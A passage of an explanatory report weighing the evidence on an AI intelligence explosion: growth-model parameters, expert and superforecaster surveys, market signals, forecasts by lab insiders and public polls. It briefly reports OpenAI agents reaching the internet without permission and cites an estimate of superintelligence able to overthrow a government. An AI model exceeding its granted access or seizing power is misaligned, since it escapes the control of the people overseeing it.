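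In the growth model, this is an argument for a low λ. If λ were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers would only double the pace of research. The loop would fade unless β were even lower.

A recent success in mathematics points the other way. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. This shows that a large group of agents can contribute to a conceptual breakthrough, which Naam had treated as the harder question. It doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered, because there is no comparison with a hundred agents working for longer.

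The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics that AI now excels at, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different areas, and both have results that can be checked. He adds that today's AI already works at about ten times human speed. A faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work as an extra researcher might, so a low λ should reduce the gains from speed less than the gains from adding researchers.

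The comparison is weakest on computing needs, because an agent can check a proof with very little computing, while testing a new training method may take a lot.

### The parameter that divides the authors

In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed the results of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with other economists. They list several things that could stop an acceleration, including shortages of data or chips, and AI that gets better at research without getting better at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They describe their numerical estimates as a very loose first draft, which is also a reason for caution about Naam's use of the model.

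Whitfill and Cunningham are most uncertain about how much an increase in AI capabilities would speed up algorithmic progress. Tadepalli instead stresses the current rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulations produce an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. But the model leaves out experiments, so it can't show how much uncertainty the chips needed to run them would add.

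Both depend on how much faster algorithms improve when AI labour increases and the stock of chips stays fixed, which is unknown. Forethought's estimates imply that this effect could be strong enough to sustain an explosion, Tadepalli's central estimate is on the borderline, and Naam thinks the effect is much too weak. It is hard to tell from past data which view is right, because companies were increasing staff and chips at the same time.

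A company could test this directly by giving similar research teams the same chips, letting some use ten times as much AI labour as the others, and comparing how much each team improved its algorithms over several months. If β is 0.5 and better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need, the teams with more AI would have to progress more than 3.2 times as fast for the loop to sustain itself. A result of 1.5 times would support Naam, and five times would support the higher estimates.

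## What surveys, forecasting panels and markets imply

People outside the AI companies can't run an experiment like that, so they have to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion from public evidence. Several groups have systematically collected such estimates, which range from a few per cent to nearly half. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. Most of the surveys also predate METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

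### Two very different numbers from one survey

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading machine-learning venues in 2022. About 15% of the people contacted replied. The survey is now three years old, and AI Impacts had not published a newer round by January 2026, though it has since published a reanalysis and a methods FAQ.

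Each respondent got one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. For one of them, 299 people rated how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technological progress, "including further progress in AI", and in less than five years this "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster".

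| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

In 2023, 29% of researchers called the argument likely or quite likely. People often report that 53% take it seriously, but that figure adds up the top three rows, which include everyone who answered "about even". The same total was 54% in 2022, according to AI Impacts. The average answer in 2023 was about 44%, using the midpoint of each band.

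That 44% is closest to the feedback factor, although it covers all technology and not just AI. It is not the probability of an explosion within a few years, because the argument has no date, concerns what "could" happen and assumes that AI already does nearly all research.

In the second version, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. In the third version, the median chance of AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

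The survey's combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. Multiplying that by the 20% gives about a 2% chance of a tenfold speed-up by 2029. This is rough because the two figures come from different groups of respondents. It is also probably too low for an intelligence explosion, since AI could take over AI research well before it can do every other task. The same survey can support both 44% and 2% because they concern different questions, so a number from it should be quoted with its question.

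### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Although the two descriptions are similar, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

Those dates are the wrong way round. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the occupations date should be no later than the tasks date. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps "occupation" made people picture a surgeon or a plumber, while "task" made them picture something smaller. The change of wording moved the date by 69 years, whereas a year of AI progress between the 2022 and 2023 rounds moved the tasks date by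 only 13.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. It asked half the respondents for the years by which the event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half for the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. It fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. People asked for probabilities have tended to give later forecasts than people asked for years.

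An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In 2023, a researcher is asked by what year high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely, and says 2043. If asked instead for the chance within 20 years, the same researcher might have given a cautious 30%. Assuming the same chance every year, the probability would then not reach 50% until 2062. The two forecasts differ by 19 years even though the researcher's view of AI is the same.

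### Threefold acceleration before 2029

The 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a more precise event, a threefold acceleration in effective compute before 2029. The experts gave it a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%.

A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning of 2027. If progress in 2027 runs at twice the old pace, 2028 has to run at four times that old pace. If nothing speeds up until July 2028, the last six months have to run at nine times the old pace to reach the same total. So someone could expect an intelligence explosion to begin in late 2028 and still give a low answer.

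All eight experts had some practice at forecasting AI trends, and five had a relevant higher degree or had done machine-learning research. They were not a cross-section of the field, and people who choose to forecast AI may expect more from it than other researchers do. The superforecasters had earned the title through a US government forecasting tournament or a public forecasting platform.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked them to estimate the chance of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

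Their written explanations show why. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in all areas, had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they also expected physical barriers and human intervention to keep AI from changing energy use or causing disasters so quickly. A superforecaster's low estimate of the chance of catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that they think an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

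### What a larger panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions. LEAP's expert group includes some insiders. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) also includes insiders, as it reports interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities.

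Even so, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

LEAP panelists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's prediction for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's report originally presented this predicted share of the panel as the chance of rapid progress, a mistake that titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

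An expected share of 23% can reflect different probabilities of rapid progress. The share would be 23% if every panelist gave rapid progress a 23% chance and thought that the whole panel would judge correctly whether it had happened. It would also be 23% if every panelist were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid anyway. If only half the panel would recognise rapid progress, and nobody would mistake slower progress for it, the same share would imply a 46% chance.

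The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now has the corrected description. Another critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, is about the three scenarios themselves. Respondents whose expectations fit none of them still had to use the nearest one.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute devoted a round of forecasts to AI research and development, partly to learn whether people expected AI to set off an explosion in its own capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of things that might change along the way, but no probability of an explosion. The median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040. That seems inconsistent with AI doing all the technical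 work, but it is a central forecast, and someone who gives an explosion a 20% chance could make the same one.

The April and May 2026 round included a question about AGI, which the institute defined strictly. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the LEAP panelists must also agree that such a system exists.

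In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and an overall median in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also give 80%, with a median date of 2047.

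An intelligence explosion could happen in 2028 even if all these dates are right. A company could automate its research with a system that it never sells, that costs ten times as much as a human researcher, or that is bad at accounting. The panelists might also not agree that a system qualifies until years after it is built.

The panel also seems to think that AGI would not necessarily bring immediate upheaval. Experts gave an average chance of 11% that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans, the top level of a ten-point scale. That is about half the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though the comparison is rough because the 11% is an average and the 20% is built from medians.

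Among people who took part in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the expected impact rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters. Events have moved faster than opinion on at least some questions. The median expert in the first rounds gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI solved one in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most.

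### Metaculus and Sentinel

Metaculus is a public website that combines its users' forecasts into a running estimate. One of its best-known AI questions is when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system. To qualify, the system has to pass several tests, including assembling a complicated model car with robotic hardware. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the date even if AI had already taken over AI research, which doesn't require robotics. Someone using the Metaculus date to judge the chance of an intelligence explosion would have to separate progress in robotics from progress in automating AI research.

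Sentinel is a small team of forecasters who look for early signs of large-scale catastrophes. They use language models to sort through millions of news items a week, then estimate the probabilities themselves. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Sentinel's new date is roughly two decades earlier than the LEAP superforecasters' date for AGI. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Sentinel revised its date half a year after the LEAP forecast, following a great deal of AI progress. Different definitions probably explain another part, because Sentinel's milestone doesn't depend on a panel's agreement. Going from today's models to superhuman ones in about two years would be hard without a large speed-up in research, so a forecaster who makes this revision should usually also raise their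 probability of an intelligence explosion, even though the new date isn't itself a forecast of one.

### Whether interest rates contain a forecast

In 2023, the economist Basil Halperin and two co-authors argued that long-term interest rates would be high if markets expected AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect AI to kill them have even less. Either way, they would lend money only at a higher rate. Companies would also push rates up by competing to borrow money to invest in AI.

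A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the expected growth of people's spending. ρ (rho) measures impatience, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

No real market has rates that high, but 31% is the rate if everyone is certain of the boom. A mere chance of a boom would raise rates much less. In an extreme case, money repaid after an explosion is worthless to the lender, who will be either very rich or dead. A 25% chance of an explosion before repayment should then reduce what the lender will pay for a bond by 25%. The table shows the resulting interest rates if the rate without this risk is 2%.

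| Chance of an explosion before repayment | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2%. On these assumptions, investors can't have thought an explosion within ten years was as likely as not. A 10% chance is much harder to rule out, because nobody knows what the rate would be without AI. If it were 1%, a 10% chance of an explosion would raise it to about 2%, but central banks and government borrowing can also easily move rates by a percentage point.

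The argument also assumes that an intelligence explosion quickly makes the whole economy grow, which many forecasters doubt. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from five groups, who expected US growth of about 2.5% a year, and only about 4% if AI progress was rapid. In the formula above, a 25% chance of that extra 1.5 points would add less than half a point to interest rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by 10% or more in 2050. An investor with those views might see little reason to sell bonds, even if they were sure that an intelligence explosion was about to happen.

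Other effects could push rates down. If most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies, workers who fear for their jobs may save more. An investor who thinks rates are too low may also find it hard to profit, because betting on higher rates can lose money for years before it pays off. In the extreme case above, the winnings would come when the investor no longer had any use for them.

Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that most investors don't confidently expect explosive economic growth. They are weak evidence against a 10% or 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, especially since most investors know no more than the public about the companies' unreleased models.

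### Estimates of the same event

Few of these forecasts can be compared directly. Each row below has a single event that more than one group forecast.

| Event | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration of effective compute over two years, before 2029 | METR pilot, 2025 | 20% | 8% | Not included |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | LEAP, spring 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
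| Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do | LEAP, spring 2026 | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |

The percentages and dates are medians. In 2025, superforecasters gave a lower chance of an acceleration than experts did, and in the LEAP round later that year, experts usually predicted more progress where the groups differed. By spring 2026, superforecasters predicted earlier dates than experts for both software tasks and AGI. Their 8% may therefore reflect the views of ten people in mid-2025 more than those of superforecasters today.

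## What people at and near the leading AI companies say

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a much higher figure than the survey medians, though for a different event. In May, in *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, meaning an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor without people. He didn't expect this in 2026, but he thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. He thought this might happen only with models well behind the best, because frontier models cost far more and take the work of many people.

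Clark's 60% estimate covers only automation. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that feedback from automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Multiplying Clark's estimate by theirs gives 36% and 12%. These figures don't account for interruptions, and the speed-up might come after 2028.

His main argument is that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI has become very good at this kind of work. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up the training code for a small language model. They made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April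 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. AI was still well behind human researchers on PostTrainBench, where the task is to improve a small model by further training. The best AI systems scored 25–28%, against 51% for versions made by the companies' own researchers.

Clark doubted that AI could yet invent radically new ideas. One team had tried a Google model on about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which the team considered interesting. Four months later, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which weakened that evidence. Someone who found Clark's reasoning persuasive in May should probably give a higher figure now, unless mathematics is unusually suited to AI, which Clark thought possible.

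He based the forecast mainly on public information. His job may still have influenced him, but outsiders can check the evidence he cites.

### Goals that people read as forecasts

In September, OpenAI said it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a goal, and OpenAI gave no probability of meeting it. The planned system would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its goal without bringing about the event Clark forecast. The company also said its reasons for automating research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

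A company's goals can turn into predictions when other people repeat them. In a preprint on recursive self-improvement, Lermen (2026) wrote that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, "predicts" an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Lermen was citing a press article, so Pachocki may have put it that way himself. But in its own post, OpenAI describes the intern as a goal and the later system as one with people in charge. Lermen also warns that statements from commercial labs need context.

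A goal is still some evidence about what will happen. OpenAI announced the research-intern goal in autumn 2025 and reported reaching it on time, although by its own measurements. Clark also points to the $500 million that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised to automate AI research, and to the hundreds of billions of dollars he counts in companies with similar aims. He finds Google DeepMind the most cautious of the three big labs. It has said that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, should be automated "when feasible", without giving a date.

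Some leaders also hope for a slower pace than their companies are working towards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that Pachocki warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown. Anthropic notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on pacing frontier development, and that its automation figures would probably change if companies did so. These are preferences, but they matter for the third factor, interruption. OpenAI has already paused training of its most capable models once, after about 1,200 of its agents reached the internet without permission, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

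### The September white paper

Clark and Pachocki both signed the white paper on automated AI research that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, at the University of Cambridge, published on 28 September. GovAI summarises the paper on its website. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter are listed first among its 22 authors, who also include Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. Song is also a vice-president of AI research at Meta. Stan reports that they all wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta to anything.

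The paper is cautious about how likely an explosion is. GovAI's summary gives no probability. It calls the evidence that feedback could radically speed up progress "preliminary", and attributes to "some experts" the view that full automation could come within a few years. The authors also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they consider an explosion far from certain. A researcher could have signed the paper while thinking an explosion 10% likely or 60% likely, so the signatures show that prominent people take the possibility seriously, but not that they share Clark's estimate.

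Press coverage picked out a more dramatic figure, that a year of progress at today's pace might take only about five weeks. 董's Chinese news report, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, traces this figure to the paper's assumptions that AI does all AI research and that the returns to research effort stay near past estimates, which the paper puts at roughly 1.2 to 1.9. On those assumptions, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a tenth of a year is about five weeks.

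That result is sensitive to the assumptions. In the growth model used earlier, with β at 0.5 and algorithms initially improving at their old rate of threefold a year, progress would become ten times faster after about two years if returns were 1.9, but only after more than eight years if they were 1.2. Reaching that speed in a year and a half therefore requires returns near the top of the range, a jump in pace when AI takes over, or a different β. Two of the estimates that Tadepalli collected, 1.07 and 0.83, are below the range.

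The authors concede that diminishing returns, scarce chips, slow training runs and hard-to-automate tasks could all hold an explosion back. Data is another obstacle, since the supply of high-quality human-made text and other natural data will probably fall short of what growing training runs need after 2028. It isn't clear that AI-generated data can fill the gap. The shortage would arrive at about the same time as the automated research Clark forecasts, so the automated researchers might have to spend much of their effort working around it. The authors also accept that productivity gains from automation so far haven't clearly passed the threshold for explosive acceleration.

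### What staff can see

Employees of AI companies use new models before anyone else does. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, its staff are using AI about one doubling ahead of what the public has. This gives them a real but limited advantage in judging when AI will take over research.

People at the leading AI companies also use far more AI than outsiders do. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most went from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Someone on a $20-a-month subscription would take 29 years to spend $7,000. By November the top figure was $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. Kahn reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three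 days' work for every day its human researchers work.

A person who directs a hundred agents all day learns more about them than a casual user can, such as which jobs they finish unattended and which they get wrong in ways that are easy to miss. But heavy use doesn't necessarily produce much more useful output, as the small rise in OpenAI's experiments showed. The company expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for code and agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up.

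The third advantage is data about the research itself. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing evidence was mostly benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much work AI does inside companies. Benchmarks also can't show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. The companies have since released some of the missing data. Anthropic published figures on AI-led research, the oversight of its agents and its allocation of computing power, and said it would give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems. In November, OpenAI reported how its researchers divide their time and how much it spends on agents relative to staff.

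Much of the evidence remains confidential, including most of what METR found most informative at Anthropic. Staff can use such evidence to judge how close automation is, but they can learn less from it about feedback after full automation, since no company has reached that stage.

### The conversation in San Francisco

Almost every discussion of AI safety that Smith, an economics writer, hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs is about an intelligence explosion. People argue about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent an explosion. Smith has come to doubt that this is the right debate to have.

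In December 2025, Richard Ren and Adam Khoja wrote in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* that most people who hear that AI will change everything imagine automated customer service and some retraining. Ren and Khoja themselves expected AI to surpass almost all human intellectual work within "a handful of years". They gave a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 a company would have AI, even if only for internal use, that could join as a remote worker and finish weeks-long projects alone.

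Two of their shorter-range predictions have already come true. They gave an 85% chance that AI would score above 90% on a standard coding test by August 2026, and by May Clark was reporting a score of 93.9%. They also gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by March 2027, and that happened about a year early. Two correct predictions at those probabilities mildly support their judgement, but neither was about an intelligence explosion.

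The people in this discussion know one another's arguments well. In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate on the intelligence explosion between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. It planned a new panel in San Francisco for October 2026 with Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt, Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla. The panel was advertised alongside *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview about agent swarms and automated research. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had both commented on Cotra's analysis of Anthropic, and Kokotajlo and Erdil debated on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November. When several people in this group revise their predicted dates in the same month, they may be responding to the same news and to each other.

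Patel also gets information by talking to researchers. He wanted details of what was happening at the frontier, so for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he invited John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, whose companies he considers relatively open.

### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. He gave no percentages.

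Mathematics changed Patel's mind more than anything else did. Ord had objected that AI is learning to prove things but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks these abilities matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, so testing a long list of recipes would be more useful to the company than testing a long list of conjectures is to mathematicians.

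Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. Clark had used the transformer as an example of the rare, paradigm-shifting ideas that AI might not be able to produce. If Douglas is right, a system that is very good at combining existing ideas could produce even some of those. But the right combination is much easier to see in hindsight, and in 2015 there were many others to try.

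Patel relies on METR's assessment and on the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic for evidence that AI is already speeding up research, so his change of mind is not separate evidence of a speedup. He does add the argument from mathematics, which anyone can assess without access to a company.

A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he saw no sign of an intelligence explosion. Patel partly agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Today's models can't learn on the job as people do, and he has argued for a year and a half that this makes them less productive. He thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. An office worker's disappointment with AI is therefore compatible with his forecast, as long as AI research depends less than office work does on learning a particular job over months.

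### Disagreement among insiders

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that software alone would drive an explosion within the next three years, with something like ten years of progress in six months. In the written summary, Patel rounds this to about 20% before 2029. Erdil is much more doubtful than Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

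Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave a figure for an even shorter period. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel's summary of it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | None; it is a goal |
| Clark, May | AI that could build its successor without people | End of 2028 | At least 60% |
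| Patel, November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | None; he expects it |
| Erdil, November | Explosion driven by software alone | Within three years | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo, November | The same explosion | Within three years | Over 50% |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Within a year | One in three |

Clark and Erdil may not disagree much, although Clark sounds far more bullish. Clark's 60% for automation, multiplied by the 20% for more than ten years of progress in one, gives 12%, which is within Erdil's range. Christiano's and Erdil's estimates are harder to reconcile. Christiano gives a higher probability than Erdil does, even though his event is at least as demanding and has a third of the time to happen. A belief that governments or companies will probably slow AI down could explain part of that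 gap, but Erdil gives a different reason for his doubts.

Erdil's doubt is about feedback. He doesn't think there is enough evidence that AI could keep improving itself many times over with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. If he and Kokotajlo both gave automation within three years an 80% chance, and neither expected an interruption, Kokotajlo's answer would imply a feedback probability of at least 63%, and Erdil's would imply 13–25%. Erdil's 2040 median suggests that he would put automation below 80%, which would make his feedback figure somewhat higher.

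Erdil's two answers can be compared if we assume that an explosion would bring full automation. A 20% chance over three years is about 7% a year, and reaching 50% by 2040 would then take only about 4% a year. At the top of his range, Erdil would therefore see the next few years as the most likely time for an explosion, with a long, slower route to automation if none happens. At the bottom of his range, the yearly chance would rise after 2029 instead.

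Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, but says it could be 2028 or 2029. He expects, with some uncertainty, a large acceleration afterwards, and thinks automated researchers would quickly fix weaknesses such as AI's need for far more data than people require. Erdil counts the limited supply of data as a reason for doubt.

Erdil is a sceptic only compared with the others in this group. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

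## What the public knows and expects

Ren and Khoja describe a public that hears AI will change everything and imagines automated customer service. This view of the public is common among people who follow AI closely. If it is accurate, most people have no view about an intelligence explosion because they don't know that anyone expects one. Polls only partly support this. In 2025, about half of American adults expected AI to match human experts within two years, and by autumn 2026 large majorities were worried about AI. There is much less evidence that people have thought about AI rapidly improving AI.

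Pollsters ask about four different things: whether people have heard of the idea, when they expect very capable AI, whether they think human-level AI would quickly lead to far more capable AI, and how worried they are. Someone may know that companies are trying to build superintelligence but doubt that they can, or may never have heard of that goal but assume that computers will outsmart people by 2030 because they keep getting better. Others may worry about AI only because of jobs. Only the third question is specific to an intelligence explosion, and pollsters rarely ask it.

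### What people have heard

Nearly all US adults have heard something about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of 1,320 adults surveyed between 16 June and 19 July, 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI and 5% had heard nothing. But people can hear a lot about AI from stories about homework and data centres without coming across recursive self-improvement.

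Fewer people knew what the companies were aiming for, at least in 2024. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports polling published that May by the research firm Public First, in which 44% of Americans said they hadn't known that many leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence. That figure is probably lower now, because superintelligence has been in the news a great deal in the two and a half years since. Some of the other 56% may not have known either, because the question gave away the answer and some people don't like to admit that they have missed something.

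People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they know. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and tested them on what AI could already do. About a quarter got at least 12 of the 16 answers right, and just under half of all respondents knew that AI could deceive people. Among the high scorers, 15% thought that something would prevent superhuman AI from being developed, compared with 31% of the low scorers. But 36% of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert thought so, and self-ratings alone would therefore have suggested that knowing more about AI makes people doubt it will become superhuman.

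### When people expect very capable AI

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the same survey. In it, 49% of adults expected expert-level AI within two years (by autumn 2027), and the same share expected superhuman AI within five (by autumn 2030). Respondents had read that expert-level AI could, among other things, carry out original scientific research from start to finish without human guidance. AI that could do this would be close to automating AI research, so nearly half the public expected something like the automation factor by 2027.

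These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If the 49% were each 60% sure of expert-level AI within two years, and everyone else gave it a 10% chance, the average probability would be about 35%.

The answer options also began with "already exists", so the 49% probably includes people who thought companies had built expert-level AI by 2025. In the 2024 poll, 28% of Americans thought that AI as smart as a human already existed, about half of the 55% who expected it by the end of the 2030s. More than 40% thought that such an AI would have to feel emotions, so not all respondents had the same kind of AI in mind.

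The two accounts of the 2025 survey differ on how soon respondents expect superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette's report describes the expected timeline as "much longer" than for expert-level AI, while the institute's summary calls it "slightly farther off". The published dates fit the institute's wording better, since the share of respondents expecting superhuman AI reaches 49% only three years later than for expert-level AI. The report's wording could still be fair if many of the remaining respondents chose dates decades away for superhuman AI. The three-year gap is between totals for all respondents, so it doesn't show how long any one person expected the move from expert-level to superhuman AI to take.

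The public was already predicting early dates in 2018. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey from that year in which 2,000 Americans estimated when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were a 54% chance by 2028 and a 70% chance by 2038. When GovAI combined the answers using the method from an earlier expert survey, the public's date for a 50% chance was 2026, compared with 2061 for the experts. The experts were given a stricter definition, but GovAI doubted that this explained such a large difference. A 2017 pilot survey with another definition had also produced early dates.

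These respondents answered in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, so they can't have based their answers on anything like today's systems. The public's dates are now close to those of many people at the AI companies, largely because the experts changed their estimates. Public First asked its question about human-level AI in 2023 and again in 2024, and the share expecting it by the end of the 2030s barely changed, from 56% to 55%, despite a year of rapid progress.

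On the narrower question of when AI will reliably complete eight-hour software tasks, the public's date in the LEAP survey was seven years later than the experts'. People seem to have a general sense that very smart machines are coming soon, but little idea of how good AI already is at particular kinds of work.

### Whether human-level AI would quickly lead to more

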